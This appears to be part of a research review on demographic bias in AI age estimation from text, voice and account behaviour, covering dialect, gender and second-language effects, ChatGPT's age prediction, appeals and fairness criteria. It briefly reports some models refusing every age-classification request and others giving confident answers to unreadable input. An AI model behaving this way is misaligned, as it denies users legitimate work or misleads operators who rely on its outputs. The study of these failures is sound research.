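These correlations are as limited as the rest of Lee's results. With only three texts, a model that assigns unusually high confidence to one misleading answer will produce a negative correlation. In the larger test by Zhang and colleagues, the confidence scores ranked minors above adults well, with an average precision of 0.957. The scores are therefore useful for choosing a cutoff, but good ranking does not establish calibration. A score of 80% need not mean that 80% of users with that score are minors.

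People's confidence in their age estimates also partly predicts their accuracy. The people who judged the Chinese conversations were right 55% of the time when they were least confident and 79% when they were most confident. Flekova and colleagues found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of −0.11 between an annotator's confidence and the size of the error. Talk of school and college made their annotators more confident, although it barely correlated with true age in that sample.

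These results are probably mixed because a model's confidence reflects how closely a text matches the writing it associates with an age group. When the clues are few or contradictory, confidence falls, and a further check is worthwhile. But a teenager who writes formally may closely match the writing associated with adults, so the features that cause the error also raise the model's confidence. Asking the model to explain its answer afterwards does not guard against this either. After Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, but it had been the least accurate and most confident model in the blind test. To find teenagers whom the model confidently misjudges, an operator needs to test it on users whose ages the operator knows from another source, including some whom the model rated as almost certainly adult.

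## Dialect, gender and accent in guesses from language

If a text-based age estimator misjudges people who write unusually for their age, it could also misjudge a whole group whose ordinary writing is unusual by the estimator's standards. Whether this happens is largely unknown. No known study compares errors in text-based age estimates between dialects, races or native languages, and research on women's and men's writing comes close to comparing these errors by gender but does not do so. The available evidence is indirect because it concerns judgments other than age.

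### The missing comparison

The main experiments on age and writing do not fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues used generated Chinese conversations, which have no real writers to sort into groups, and Lee had only three writers. The guessing game by Nguyen and colleagues used 200 Twitter users, with almost equal numbers of each sex at every age. This would have allowed a comparison between the sexes, but the published age errors combine them.

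The closest audit concerns authorship attribution, in which software matches an anonymous text to one of several known writers. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, collected Reddit comments by people who had stated their native language, gender or birth year beside their username. They found no bias by any of these traits in how often the software chose the wrong author. When they removed the true author from the candidates, the software tended to choose someone from the same group as the true author.

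Writing therefore carries traces of these traits, which an age estimator could detect. The audit also shows that software can treat groups equally when the task is easy and still make errors that differ by group when errors are unavoidable. Guessing an age from a few messages is closer to the second situation.

Direct testing is difficult partly because few collections of text record both dialect and age. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) provides 830,000 tweets associated with African American neighbourhoods, but it infers the association from census data and tweet locations, and does not give the writers' ages. *Arap-Tweet* (2018) labels 1,100 Arabic-speaking Twitter users by region, sex and age, but its annotators guessed some of the ages from profile photographs, with help from a Microsoft website that estimates age from faces. The age labels may therefore contain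 the biases of facial age estimation.

### How models rate African American English

There is much more evidence on how language models judge other qualities of people who write in African American English (AAE). Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 35 pairs of short texts, each pair with the same content in standard American English and AAE. The models answered yes or no to questions such as whether the speaker was educated. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAE.

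| Judgment | Average change (percentage points) | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

These are very large effects, although the first varied from 14.5 points in one model to almost 99 in another. They may be smaller for ordinary messages. Törnberg wrote the AAE versions by systematically adding documented features, such as the "be" that marks a repeated action ("he be walking to school"), and real speakers may use these features more sparingly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) looked for five such features in 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers and found none of them in 37 excerpts.

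Hofmann and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that models hold a covert prejudice against AAE in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They compared AAE tweets with close standard English translations that kept even the original typing errors. Models associated the AAE versions with negative stereotypes, but made fairly positive statements about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, note that this contrast was especially strong in the newer models, trained with human feedback. In their own experiment on two open models, they found that stating an identity and writing in the associated dialect can change a model's behaviour in opposite directions.

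Törnberg found a similar contrast in hiring judgments. Giving the person described in a text a name common among Black Americans raised the share of "hireable" answers by 3 points, while writing the text in AAE lowered it by 31. An operator that tested its age estimator only by changing users' names or telling the model their race could therefore miss a large dialect effect.

### Why adults who speak AAE might seem young

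The best-known hypothesis about dialect and age is that classifiers underestimate the ages of adults who grew up speaking AAE. Young people of many backgrounds pick up slang from AAE, often through music and social media, so most of the people who use such a word in a general collection of text may be young. A classifier trained on that collection would then treat the word as a sign of youth, even though adults who grew up speaking AAE may have used it all their lives.

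An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 20% of minors and 4% of adults in the general population use a certain word, but that among AAE speakers, 40% of minors and 32% of adults use it. In both groups, one user in ten is a minor. A classifier that has learned almost entirely from the general population will estimate a 36% chance that anyone who uses the word is a minor. That is correct for the general population, but the true figure for AAE speakers is 12%.

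On this hypothesis, a service with a cutoff of 30% would wrongly flag as minors 4% of adults in general and 32% of adults who speak AAE. It would also recognise 40% of minors who speak AAE, compared with 20% of other minors, and so protect them better.

The closest evidence comes from human readers. When Flekova and colleagues asked Americans to guess Twitter users' ages, one group of words that lowered the guesses included "bruh", "fam", "doin" and "dawg". People who used these words more were younger on average, with a correlation of −0.18 between use and true age. But among people of the same true age, those who used them more still tended to get lower guesses (−0.12), as did those who made more use of a group that included "homies" and "ya'll" (−0.16).

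This supports the step from slang to youth, but not the whole hypothesis. Many people who do not speak AAE also use these words, and Flekova and colleagues did not divide the users by race or dialect. The effect is also small, and the guesses came from people.

A large language model might avoid the error by recognising the dialect and giving the slang less weight. In the test by De Timmerman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the five AAE features with an F1 score of 0.91 when it reasoned before answering, though GPT-4.1 mini reached only 0.65. A model that recognises a dialect may still not take it into account in other tasks. When the models had to continue the same conversations, the version of Gemini that was best at detecting AAE used it least.

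### Why children who speak AAE might seem old

The opposite error is also plausible. People overestimate the ages of Black boys in some settings, and a model could learn the same association from what people write. If the model inferred from a child's dialect that the child was Black, it might then overestimate the child's age.

A model could also overestimate the age of children who speak AAE without relying on a stereotype. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. The model may have been trained on too little text by AAE-speaking children to detect the signs of childhood in their messages. Since most users of a general chatbot are adults, it would then guess that these children are adults.

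The hypotheses about slang and about children could both be true. A model could underestimate the ages of AAE-speaking adults and overestimate those of AAE-speaking children. These errors could cancel out in the group's average signed error, even though the service missed more of the group's minors and misflagged more of its adults.

The ratings in Törnberg's experiment don't establish either hypothesis. A model might call a speaker uneducated because it takes the speaker for a schoolchild or for an adult who left school early. A text can lack a professional tone because a 15-year-old wrote it or because a 45-year-old wrote it to a friend. There is also no way to convert a change of 69 percentage points in "educated" answers into years of age.

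Bias in detecting anger is only weak evidence that AAE speakers will seem younger. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion-recognition software on tweets from Los Angeles. Among tweets that were not angry, one popular model wrongly detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those with many AAE features. People who judge age from tweets also associate anger with youth, but Flekova and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.07 between anger and guessed age, so even a large error about anger would probably change the age estimate very little.

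### People writing in a second language

Age guesses can also be wrong in either direction for people who write in a second language. An adult still learning English may seem young because they use short sentences and simple words and make grammatical mistakes, as a child does. A teenager who learned English mainly from textbooks may write formally and know little slang, and so seem adult. Which error is more common probably depends on how well people know the language and where they learned it.

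*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that AI-text detectors systematically classify English texts by non-native speakers as machine-written, while classifying native speakers' texts correctly. A text classifier can therefore mistake features of non-native English for evidence of something unrelated. An age estimator might make a similar mistake, but this finding doesn't show whether it would guess too high or too low.

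*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also criticises fairness research for comparing kinds of writers while ignoring the conditions in which they write. If a future study of age compared language learners' class essays with native speakers' chat messages, the learners might seem older only because essays are more formal.

Second-language writers could also face more age checks even if their ages are guessed as accurately as other people's. In the study by Flekova and colleagues, American readers were less confident about the ages of people whose tweets included Spanish words such as "gracias" and "corazon" than about users of any other group of words. Their guesses were not necessarily worse. But if software were also less confident about these users, a service that sent uncertain cases for a further check would ask bilingual users for a selfie or document more often than other users.

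### Girls' and boys' writing

No known study shows whether software judges girls' writing to be older or younger than that of boys of the same age. Existing research weakly suggests that it judges girls' writing to be younger.

Early studies of tweets and blogs found some of the same habits in women's writing as in young people's. Nguyen and colleagues report that women tend to use more pronouns, emoticons, emotion words and expressions such as "lol" and "omg". Young people also use more internet acronyms and refer to themselves more often. In Nguyen and colleagues' guessing game, players were less certain of a female user's sex the older she was (a correlation of 0.27). This suggests that much of what players considered typically female was typical of young women in particular.

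*How Old Do You Think I Am?* (Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues, 2013) found that most changes in language use occur at young ages. Flekova and colleagues summarise the trends as similar for both sexes. Similar trends can still lead to unequal age estimates. Suppose that both sexes use one fewer acronym per thousand words for every two years of age, but that women use one more per thousand than men of the same age. A model that ignored sex would then estimate women to be two years younger than men of the same age.

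Human readers seem to make an error of this kind. Flekova and colleagues asked readers to guess the sex and age of Twitter users in separate experiments, with different users in each. Women were more likely than men to use words such as "friend", "boyfriend" and "bff" (a correlation of 0.31), and readers underestimated the ages of people who used a very similar group of words (−0.13 after allowing for true age). Readers also treated politics and business as signs of both a male writer and an older one. They therefore probably underestimated women's ages compared with men's, but this is an inference, because neither experiment compared age errors by sex. The people whose ages they guessed also appear to have been adults.

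If the same is true of software and teenagers, text estimators would miss more boys than girls and wrongly flag more women than men as minors. Most face algorithms show the reverse pattern, missing more girls. A service could not assume that combining the two methods would cancel the errors, because a new user may have sent a photograph but few messages, or many messages and no photograph.

Unbalanced training data could create or enlarge the gap. In *Arap-Tweet*, women are the majority in the youngest group and the minority in the older groups. A model trained on such data could learn to treat signs of a female writer as signs of youth, even if age affected women's and men's writing in the same way.

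### Estimating age from a voice

A recording contains evidence of age that a written message lacks, including pitch, speaking rate and articulation. Stewart and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models that accept audio can use this evidence. In five studies, they asked models whether American children aged about 5 to 11 were over 13, so every "yes" was wrong. The table shows the share of "yes" answers, excluding refusals and technical errors.

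| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% | – | 23.8% |
| Ages 5–10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% | – | 39.5% |
| Ages 5–10, scripted, varied noise | 6.1% | – | 17.4% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

The voice clearly helps, since Gemini and GPT-4o were wrong more than half the time from transcripts of the same 30-second recordings. But the models' estimates were still poor. On the scripted recordings, Gemini's estimates had an MAE of 1.5 years, while guessing 7 for every child would have given 1.1. In the noise study, only 6.1% of Gemini's answers were wrong, but it wrongly passed 68% of the children at least once in 27 attempts.

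Stewart and colleagues also found three kinds of failure that produced no warning:

- **Corrupted input.** A software library encoded the recordings twice, so Gemini received unreadable data. It still returned confident answers, with an average estimate of 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. For one 7-year-old, updating the library changed the estimate from 48 to 7.
- **A replaced model.** OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview during the research. Its successor refused all 924 requests to say whether a child was over 13.
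- **Contradictory answers.** Nemotron said that the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of the spontaneous recordings of younger children, but gave an age over 13 for only 8.9% of them when asked for a number.

Stewart and colleagues report their results by model and type of recording, not by the children's sex or accent. All the children spoke American English, which could include AAE. The experiments included no teenagers or adults, so they cannot show which groups of adults the models would mistake for minors.

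There is reason to expect age estimates from voice to err differently for boys and girls, because boys' voices fall much further in pitch at puberty. Pitch therefore separates men from boys better than women from girls. An estimator that relied heavily on pitch might classify a 14-year-old boy with a deep voice as a man, and might not reliably distinguish a 16-year-old girl from a 25-year-old woman. It is unclear whether these errors would affect one sex more than the other overall.

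Accent and dialect could matter most in products that convert speech to text before estimating age. Stewart and colleagues note that many voice products still work this way. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which the AAE "be" that marks repeated action impaired speech recognition. If the software turned "he be walking" into "he'd be walking", the age estimator would receive words the child never said. Such mistakes would make the estimates for AAE speakers noisier, and possibly biased, even if the estimator handled written AAE well.

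Refusals could also create a gap. GPT-4o Audio Preview refused to say whether the speaker was over 13 for 94% of the scripted recordings of younger children, but it almost never refused in the other collection. The two collections differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. If a model refused more often for one accent, a service that treated those speakers as adults would miss more children with that accent, and a service that treated them as minors would wrongly flag more adults with it.

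### A matched test for dialect

The dialect question could be settled by comparing age estimates for texts that differ in dialect but not in content or the writer's age. Researchers would collect messages from AAE speakers of known age and ask people fluent in both varieties to translate them into standard English. For each writer, they would calculate:

d = age estimated from the AAE version − age estimated from the standard version

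Both versions have the same author, so the true age cancels and d is the difference between the two signed errors. A value of −2 means the AAE wording makes the writer seem two years younger. If an estimator gives the probability that the writer is a minor, the researchers could compare log-odds instead of years.

They would need to report d separately for minors and adults, because the hypotheses make different predictions:

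| Hypothesis | Minors who speak AAE | Adults who speak AAE |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads AAE slang as youthful | d below 0 | d below 0 |
| The model assumes that Black children are older | d above 0 | No clear prediction |
| The model does not recognise signs of age in AAE | d above 0 | d below 0 |
| Dialect has no effect | d near 0 | d near 0 |

People should write the translations. De Timmerman and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting can produce stereotyped or unnatural AAE. They cite a study in which models' scores on reasoning tests fell much less when AAE features were added by rule than when people wrote the AAE versions. A test with artificial AAE could therefore underestimate the problem.

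A translator may make a message more formal. Models can mistake formality for maturity, so the standard version could seem older for a reason unrelated to dialect. To measure this effect, another AAE speaker could rewrite each message in AAE. Another version could keep the AAE grammar but replace the slang. If the gap disappeared in that version, slang would be the likely cause.

The matched design also needs fewer people. If d has a standard deviation of 4 years, about 125 writers in each age group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one year. Comparing unrelated AAE and standard English writers would take about 770 of each, assuming each group's errors have a standard deviation of 7 years.

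Part of the material already exists in the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which contains more than 220 interviews with AAE speakers born between 1888 and 2005, so researchers can calculate each speaker's age when interviewed. But these are transcripts of speech, and the 48 interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues selected include nobody born after 1999. Researchers would probably have to collect new messages from teenagers, with their parents' consent.

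Translated pairs isolate the effect of wording, but AAE speakers and other users may also write about different things. The study would therefore also need people of the same ages from both groups to answer the same questions in their own words. The signed errors on those answers would show how far the estimator misjudges each group's age in practice, and the translated pairs would show how much of the difference between groups comes from dialect.

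## Account-based prediction and the correction of wrong guesses

When OpenAI rolled out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, it named four inputs: how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, usage patterns over time, and stated age. The current help page also lists the general topics a user talks about. Stated age is the only demographic trait among these inputs, but several of the others depend on a person's job, schooling or household, which differ between demographic groups.

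A 35-year-old woman who cleans a hospital during the day might open a ChatGPT account when she enrols in evening classes to finish her high-school diploma.

### From sign-up to prediction

She enters her true birth date, but this does not settle how ChatGPT will treat her. OpenAI describes age prediction as an extra check that can place an account in the teen version even if its owner has given an adult birth date. Her account also has no history yet. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age" and promised to default to the under-18 experience when it lacked confidence or information.

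OpenAI apparently does not apply that rule strictly, which would start nearly every new account in the teen version. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, registered several test accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, these accounts got the adult version and ChatGPT never asked the testers for proof of age. A stated adult age therefore seems to strongly influence which version a user gets, at least at first.

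The prediction can change as the account gains history. If an update suggests that the cleaner may be under 18, her account stays active but switches to the teen version, and she receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. OpenAI's help pages give no schedule for these updates, but each one is another chance for error. If a monthly prediction had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging her as a minor, and the errors were independent, she would have an 11% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. At 2% a month, the chance would be 22%. The real yearly figures would be lower because her working hours and homework change little from month to month, so the software's errors would mostly repeat. Repeated prediction also gives the service more chances to detect a minor it missed at first.

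### What is known about accuracy

OpenAI's pages on age prediction contain no error rates, overall or by group. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, complained about this omission in August 2026 in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

The only available figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, the system would class about 12 million minors as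 adults, but the true number is probably lower because those who give their real age should get the teen version anyway.

The 12% miss rate is also hard to interpret without the error rate for adults, because moving the cutoff lowers one rate and raises the other. The figure is consistent with large differences between groups, since two groups of equal size with miss rates of 4% and 20% would average 12%.

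The Youth AI Safety Institute's test was much less favourable to OpenAI. Over seven days, testers using the age-19 accounts wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats during and after school hours. They mentioned locker combinations, middle-school homework, the start of puberty and needing their parents' permission. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Fowler points out that a week is a long time for a child to go without the protections.

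This result is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 12%. A system with that rate would miss all three accounts less than 0.2% of the time if its errors were independent. They probably were not, because the testers worked from the same plan. The accounts may also have been ineligible for age prediction, since OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* implies that not every personal account is eligible. Or the system may need more than a week of use to overrule a stated age. The test shows that a child who claims to be 19 can go undetected for a week, but not how many do. It also did not compare demographic groups.

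### Complaints from misflagged adults

Adults began to complain before the full launch. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes a thread with hundreds of upvotes, started by a user whom the system had flagged as a minor. Another subscriber asked why credit card payments did not count as proof of adulthood. A card is some evidence of age, and Google uses a payment method as a signal, but a teenager may be using a parent's card. Giving cards more weight would also help only the adults who pay for the service by card.

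TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports similar complaints, including from people who would not send a selfie to fix the mistake. The reporter guesses from OpenAI's list of signals that new accounts and late-night use lead to wrong flags, but this is not a finding about the people who complained.

Public complaints show that OpenAI misflags some adults as minors, but not how often. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so if 100 million are minors, roughly 900 million are adults. Suppose that 500 people complain publicly. If one misflagged adult in 100 complains, OpenAI has misflagged 50,000 adults, or about 0.006% of them, but if only one in 10,000 complains, it has misflagged five million, or about 0.6%. Some of the people complaining may actually be minors.

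Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. People who post on English-language forums about software are not a random sample of adults, so a group that seldom posts there could have a high error rate but almost no visible complaints.

### How neutral signals can treat groups differently

No known study measures how ChatGPT's predictions vary by group, so what follows is inference from the signals. Suppose that one user in ten is a minor, and that a model has learned these (invented) rates from its users:

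| Sign | Minors | Adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive during school hours | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Asks about school subjects | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Account less than a month old | 30% | 15% | 2 |

Before seeing any signs, the model puts the odds that a user is a minor at 1 to 9. If it treats the signs as independent, it multiplies these odds by the ratio for each sign:

odds of being a minor = 1/9 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 4

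The hospital cleaner shows all three signs because she cannot use her phone at work, is studying for a diploma and has just joined. The model therefore gives her 4 to 1 odds of being a minor, which is an 80% chance. It gives an adult with none of the signs a chance of about 0.6%. The model has no data on either person's sex, ethnicity or income.

With a cutoff of 50%, this model flags everyone who is inactive during school hours and asks about school subjects, however old the account is. If the two signs are independent among adults, it misflags 3% of them (30% of 10%). In a group where 60% of adults have daytime jobs that keep them off their phones and 20% are studying school subjects, it misflags 12%. Any ethnic group or sex over-represented in such jobs and courses would also have a higher error rate.

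The same model detects 54% of minors overall (90% of 60%). But home-schooled teenagers may use ChatGPT in the middle of the day. If only 30% of them are inactive during school hours, the model detects 18% (30% of 60%). The model would also tend to miss a 16-year-old who has left school for a job.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gives an example of this kind of reasoning. Researchers asked language models to guess users' age brackets from their chats and search histories. The instructions included a sample answer that placed a user in the 18-to-24 bracket for asking about registering to vote for the first time and getting a first driving licence. That guess is sensible for most people but would be badly wrong for a 45-year-old immigrant who had just become a citizen. The youngest bracket began at 18, so the study did not test whether models mistake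 adults for minors.

If a mother and her 14-year-old son share an account, its hours of use and topics reflect both of them, and any single age prediction will be wrong for one. If the mother verifies her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so it will not detect the son however he uses it. Sharing is probably more common in households with fewer devices, so children in those households would be more likely to lose protection this way.

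*A-GE* (2026) tests a different kind of behavioural check, which uses fine-grained motion to decide whether someone is above an age limit. Its accuracy varied by sex and age and was highest for underage females, but the researchers treat the differences as measured variation, not as proof of a demographic gap. Motion is too unlike account history for the result to apply to ChatGPT, but the study shows that developers of behavioural checks can report results by group.

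In *A-GE*, wrong decisions were also closer to the cutoff, on average, than correct ones at every age limit from 14 to 21. When this is true, a service can find many of its errors by asking only borderline users for a further check. This approach would have missed the cleaner in the example, because the model's 80% rating was not borderline.

### The way back to an adult account

If ChatGPT moves the cleaner to the teen version, she can keep using it or try to prove her age through Persona, the outside company that runs OpenAI's checks. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both. OpenAI does not receive the images, and Persona deletes them within seven days. If she passes, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and stops predicting her age.

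In January 2026 OpenAI promised that wrongly placed adults would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". But according to the current help page, verification is not available for every account. Adults who lose access to the adult version after an updated prediction can verify at any time, while other users have to check whether the option is open to them. The mobile app has made this more confusing by showing the "Verify age" button to some people who cannot use it.

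A document must be valid and show the holder's full name, date of birth and photograph, so an expired licence or a birth certificate is not enough. OpenAI lists residency permits and employment authorisation cards among the common examples, which should help immigrants. Persona also compares the photograph with the selfie, so an adult who looks very different from an old photograph could fail even with a valid document.

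According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the teen protections may stay in place after an unsuccessful check, and a user who reaches the limit of failed attempts has to contact support. In Italy, where the law requires verification, an account can also be deactivated if the user misses a deadline. A separate check through the payments company Stripe then restores access but does not change the user's age category, so an adult who wants the teen protections removed still has to pass the Persona check afterwards.

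### How errors accumulate

An adult who tries every route stays in the teen version only after failing each check in turn. Suppose two groups, E and F, each have 100,000 adult users. The software flags some of them as minors, a selfie check judges some of those too young, and some of the people it rejects have no acceptable document. The number of misflagged adults who lack one is unknown. Document ownership very likely differs between groups, because passports and driving licences cost money and people who neither drive nor travel abroad have less reason to get them. All the rates in this example are assumed.

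| Stage | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Adult users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Misflagged from account behaviour | 2%, or 2,000 | 4%, or 4,000 |
| Of those, judged too young from a selfie | 20%, or 400 | 40%, or 1,600 |
| Of those, without an acceptable document | 5%, or 20 | 15%, or 240 |

Group F has twice the error rate at each of the first two stages and three times the rate of missing documents. Its members are therefore twelve times as likely to end up stuck. Auditing each stage separately would show only moderate differences.

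The result changes if many people refuse to be checked. Suppose that half of the misflagged adults in each group will not send a selfie or a document. Then 1,010 adults in group E stay in the teen version (1,000 who refuse and 10 who fail), and 2,120 in group F. The ratio between the groups falls from twelve to about two, but far more adults are affected. The surveys of Americans and Australians suggest that reluctance is common enough for the first guess to matter more, perhaps, than the checks that follow.

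Errors do not always compound against the same group. If behaviour or writing made women seem younger, but a face check judged them older than men of the same age, more women would need the check and more of them would pass it. Errors probably do compound against adults just over 18, because their behaviour is closest to that of minors, their faces are the hardest to distinguish from minors' faces, and they have had the least time to acquire documents. The rates at the later stages have to come from people who reached those stages, because rates for the whole adult population would make the chain look safer than it is.

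A minor needs to pass only one check to be treated as an adult, so each extra way for adults to correct a wrong guess also gives minors another chance to get through. Suppose the software detects 80% of 17-year-olds in each of two groups, and half of those detected try the selfie check. If the check wrongly passes 2% of those who try it in the first group and 10% in the second, the share of missed minors rises from 20% to 20.8% in the first group and 24% in the second. A minor who passes has a verified adult account, and OpenAI no longer runs the predictions that might have caught the mistake.

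### What appeals leave out

Minors mistaken for adults have little reason to appeal. Even one who wanted the protections would struggle to get them, because OpenAI does not show the "Verify age" option in the account settings of people it has identified as adults. The user can turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, but this does not restore all the teen protections. Parents cannot verify a teenager's age for them. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, telling the chatbot the user's age did not help either.

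The problem can also affect teenagers who started in the right version. OpenAI is gradually starting to move teen accounts to adult accounts automatically, and it warns the user and any linked parent about a week ahead. After the move, the parent can no longer manage the account or receive safety alerts. If the move comes too early, OpenAI tells the teenager to verify "if Verify age is available", but the option disappears once the account counts as an adult's. The week of warning may therefore be the best chance to correct the mistake, and only the teenager can complete the check.

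OpenAI wrote in January that it uses what it learns from deployment to refine the model, but did not explain how much of that comes from appeals. A company that relied on appeals could make its system worse while its appeal numbers improved. In the earlier example with scores on the log-odds scale, a cutoff at 50% missed 16% of 17-year-olds and misflagged 2.3% of 22-year-olds. Raising the cutoff to 73% would reduce the misflagged share to 0.13%, and appeals from that age group would probably fall by about 94%. The higher cutoff would also miss half of the 17-year-olds, and none of them would appear in the appeals data.

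Appeals also give a distorted picture of which adults are misflagged. Suppose again that the software misflags 2% of adults in group E and 4% in group F, but that 60% of the misflagged adults in group E appeal successfully and only 25% in group F do. Perhaps fewer people in group F have documents, read the language of the help pages or trust a company with their face. Out of 100,000 adults in each group, the company would record 1,200 errors in group E and 1,000 in group F. It would conclude that the software was slightly less accurate for group E, even though the true error rate was twice as high for group F.

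Retraining on these records could widen the gap. Each successful appeal gives the company a confirmed example of an adult the software misclassified as a minor, and most of these examples would come from group E. If the company also treated everyone who did not appeal as a minor, it would mislabel 3,000 adults in group F but only 800 in group E. The next version of the software would learn from those labels to associate the behavior of adults in group F with minors.

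## Fairness criteria and the choice of threshold

The same cutoff can produce very different error rates in two groups. Judging whether it is fair therefore requires deciding which error rates should be equal across groups, or how high any of them may be. Researchers have proposed several criteria, which protect different people.

### Five criteria and whom they protect

For any group g, let

m_g = the share of the group's minors whom the service treats as adults

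f_g = the share of the group's adults whom the service treats as minors

| Criterion | Condition for groups 1 and 2 | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal missed-minor rates | m₁ = m₂ | Children in the group that the service would otherwise miss more often |
| Equal misflagged-adult rates | f₁ = f₂ | Adults in the group that the service would otherwise flag more often |
| Equalised odds | m₁ = m₂ and f₁ = f₂ | Both of the above |
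| Equal calibration | In each group, a share v of the users with score v are minors | The operator, who can rely on a score without knowing the user's group |
| Ceiling on the worst group | The larger of m₁ and m₂ is at most c | Children in the worst-protected group |

Calibration applies to software that outputs a probability. Predictive parity is the equivalent for a yes-or-no decision, and requires that minors make up the same share of flagged users in each group. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to whoever makes the decisions, and equal error rates to the people they judge. This fits age checks, because a 15-year-old needs the service to recognise them as a minor but gains nothing if most other flagged users are also minors.

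Error rates can be equal across groups and still be high, as when a service misses half the minors in both groups. A ceiling on each group's missed-minor rate prevents this, but one group's rate could still be just under the limit while the other's is near zero.

### Why the criteria conflict

A service can satisfy equalised odds exactly and still produce more reliable flags in a group with a larger share of minors. Suppose it catches 90% of minors and misflags 5% of adults in each of two groups of 1,000 users. In the first group, 10% of users are minors. The service flags 90 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults, so 67% of the flagged users are minors. In the second group, 30% of users are minors. The service flags 270 of the 300 minors and 35 of the 700 adults, so 89% of the flagged users are minors.

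If p is the share of a group's users who are minors and q is the share of its flagged users who are minors, the definitions imply that

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × (1 − m)

Two groups with the same q and m but different p must therefore have different values of f. To lower q to 67% in the younger group while still catching 90% of the group's minors, the service would have to misflag 19% of the group's adults instead of 5%.

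Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict for COMPAS, software that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, and for any similar tool. COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity, but it misclassified Black defendants as high risk at twice the rate of white defendants. The two criteria are compatible only if the groups have the same base rate (for age inference, the same share of minors) or the software never flags anyone wrongly.

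Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about probability scores. Applied to age, it concerns three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, minors have the same average score in both groups, and so do adults. All three can hold only if the software predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of minors. They also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. The theorem applies to any scoring method, including human judgement.

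The conflict can arise even when a given score means the same probability of being a minor in both groups. Suppose the software can distinguish only two kinds of user, and correctly gives one kind a 60% chance of being a minor and the other 5%. The first kind makes up 100 of every 1,000 users in group 1 and 400 of every 1,000 in group 2. With a cutoff of 50%, the service leaves 43% of the minors in group 1 unprotected, compared with 11% in group 2, and wrongly restricts 4% of the adults in group 1, compared with 22% in group 2.

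Despite these results, an operator can still equalize error rates by giving up equal calibration. It can also keep missed minors below a set limit, whatever the mix of ages, because it can always flag more people. The conflict also shrinks as the software improves. If the service in the first example caught 99% of minors and misflagged 0.1% of adults, minors would make up 99.1% of flagged users in one group and 99.8% in the other.

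The theorem also does not justify the gap between girls and boys in NIST's tests. If both sexes use a service alike, minors make up nearly the same share of its female and male users, so there is no mathematical reason to miss more girls than boys.

### A higher challenge age for everyone

The simplest remedy is to raise the challenge age for all users, which requires no information about anyone's sex or race. The figures below, from the August 2025 edition by Hanaoka and colleagues, show the effect of raising it from 25 to 28 when age is estimated from application photographs. The minors are aged 14 to 17, and the last column gives equal weight to each age from 18 to 71.

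| Algorithm | Girls missed | Boys missed | Adults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| innovatrics-001 | 2.4% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 19.7% |
| regula-000 | 1.2% → 0.3% | 0.3% → 0.1% | 12.6% → 19.0% |
| yoti-003 | 5.6% → 1.4% | 0.8% → 0.3% | 9.2% → 15.2% |
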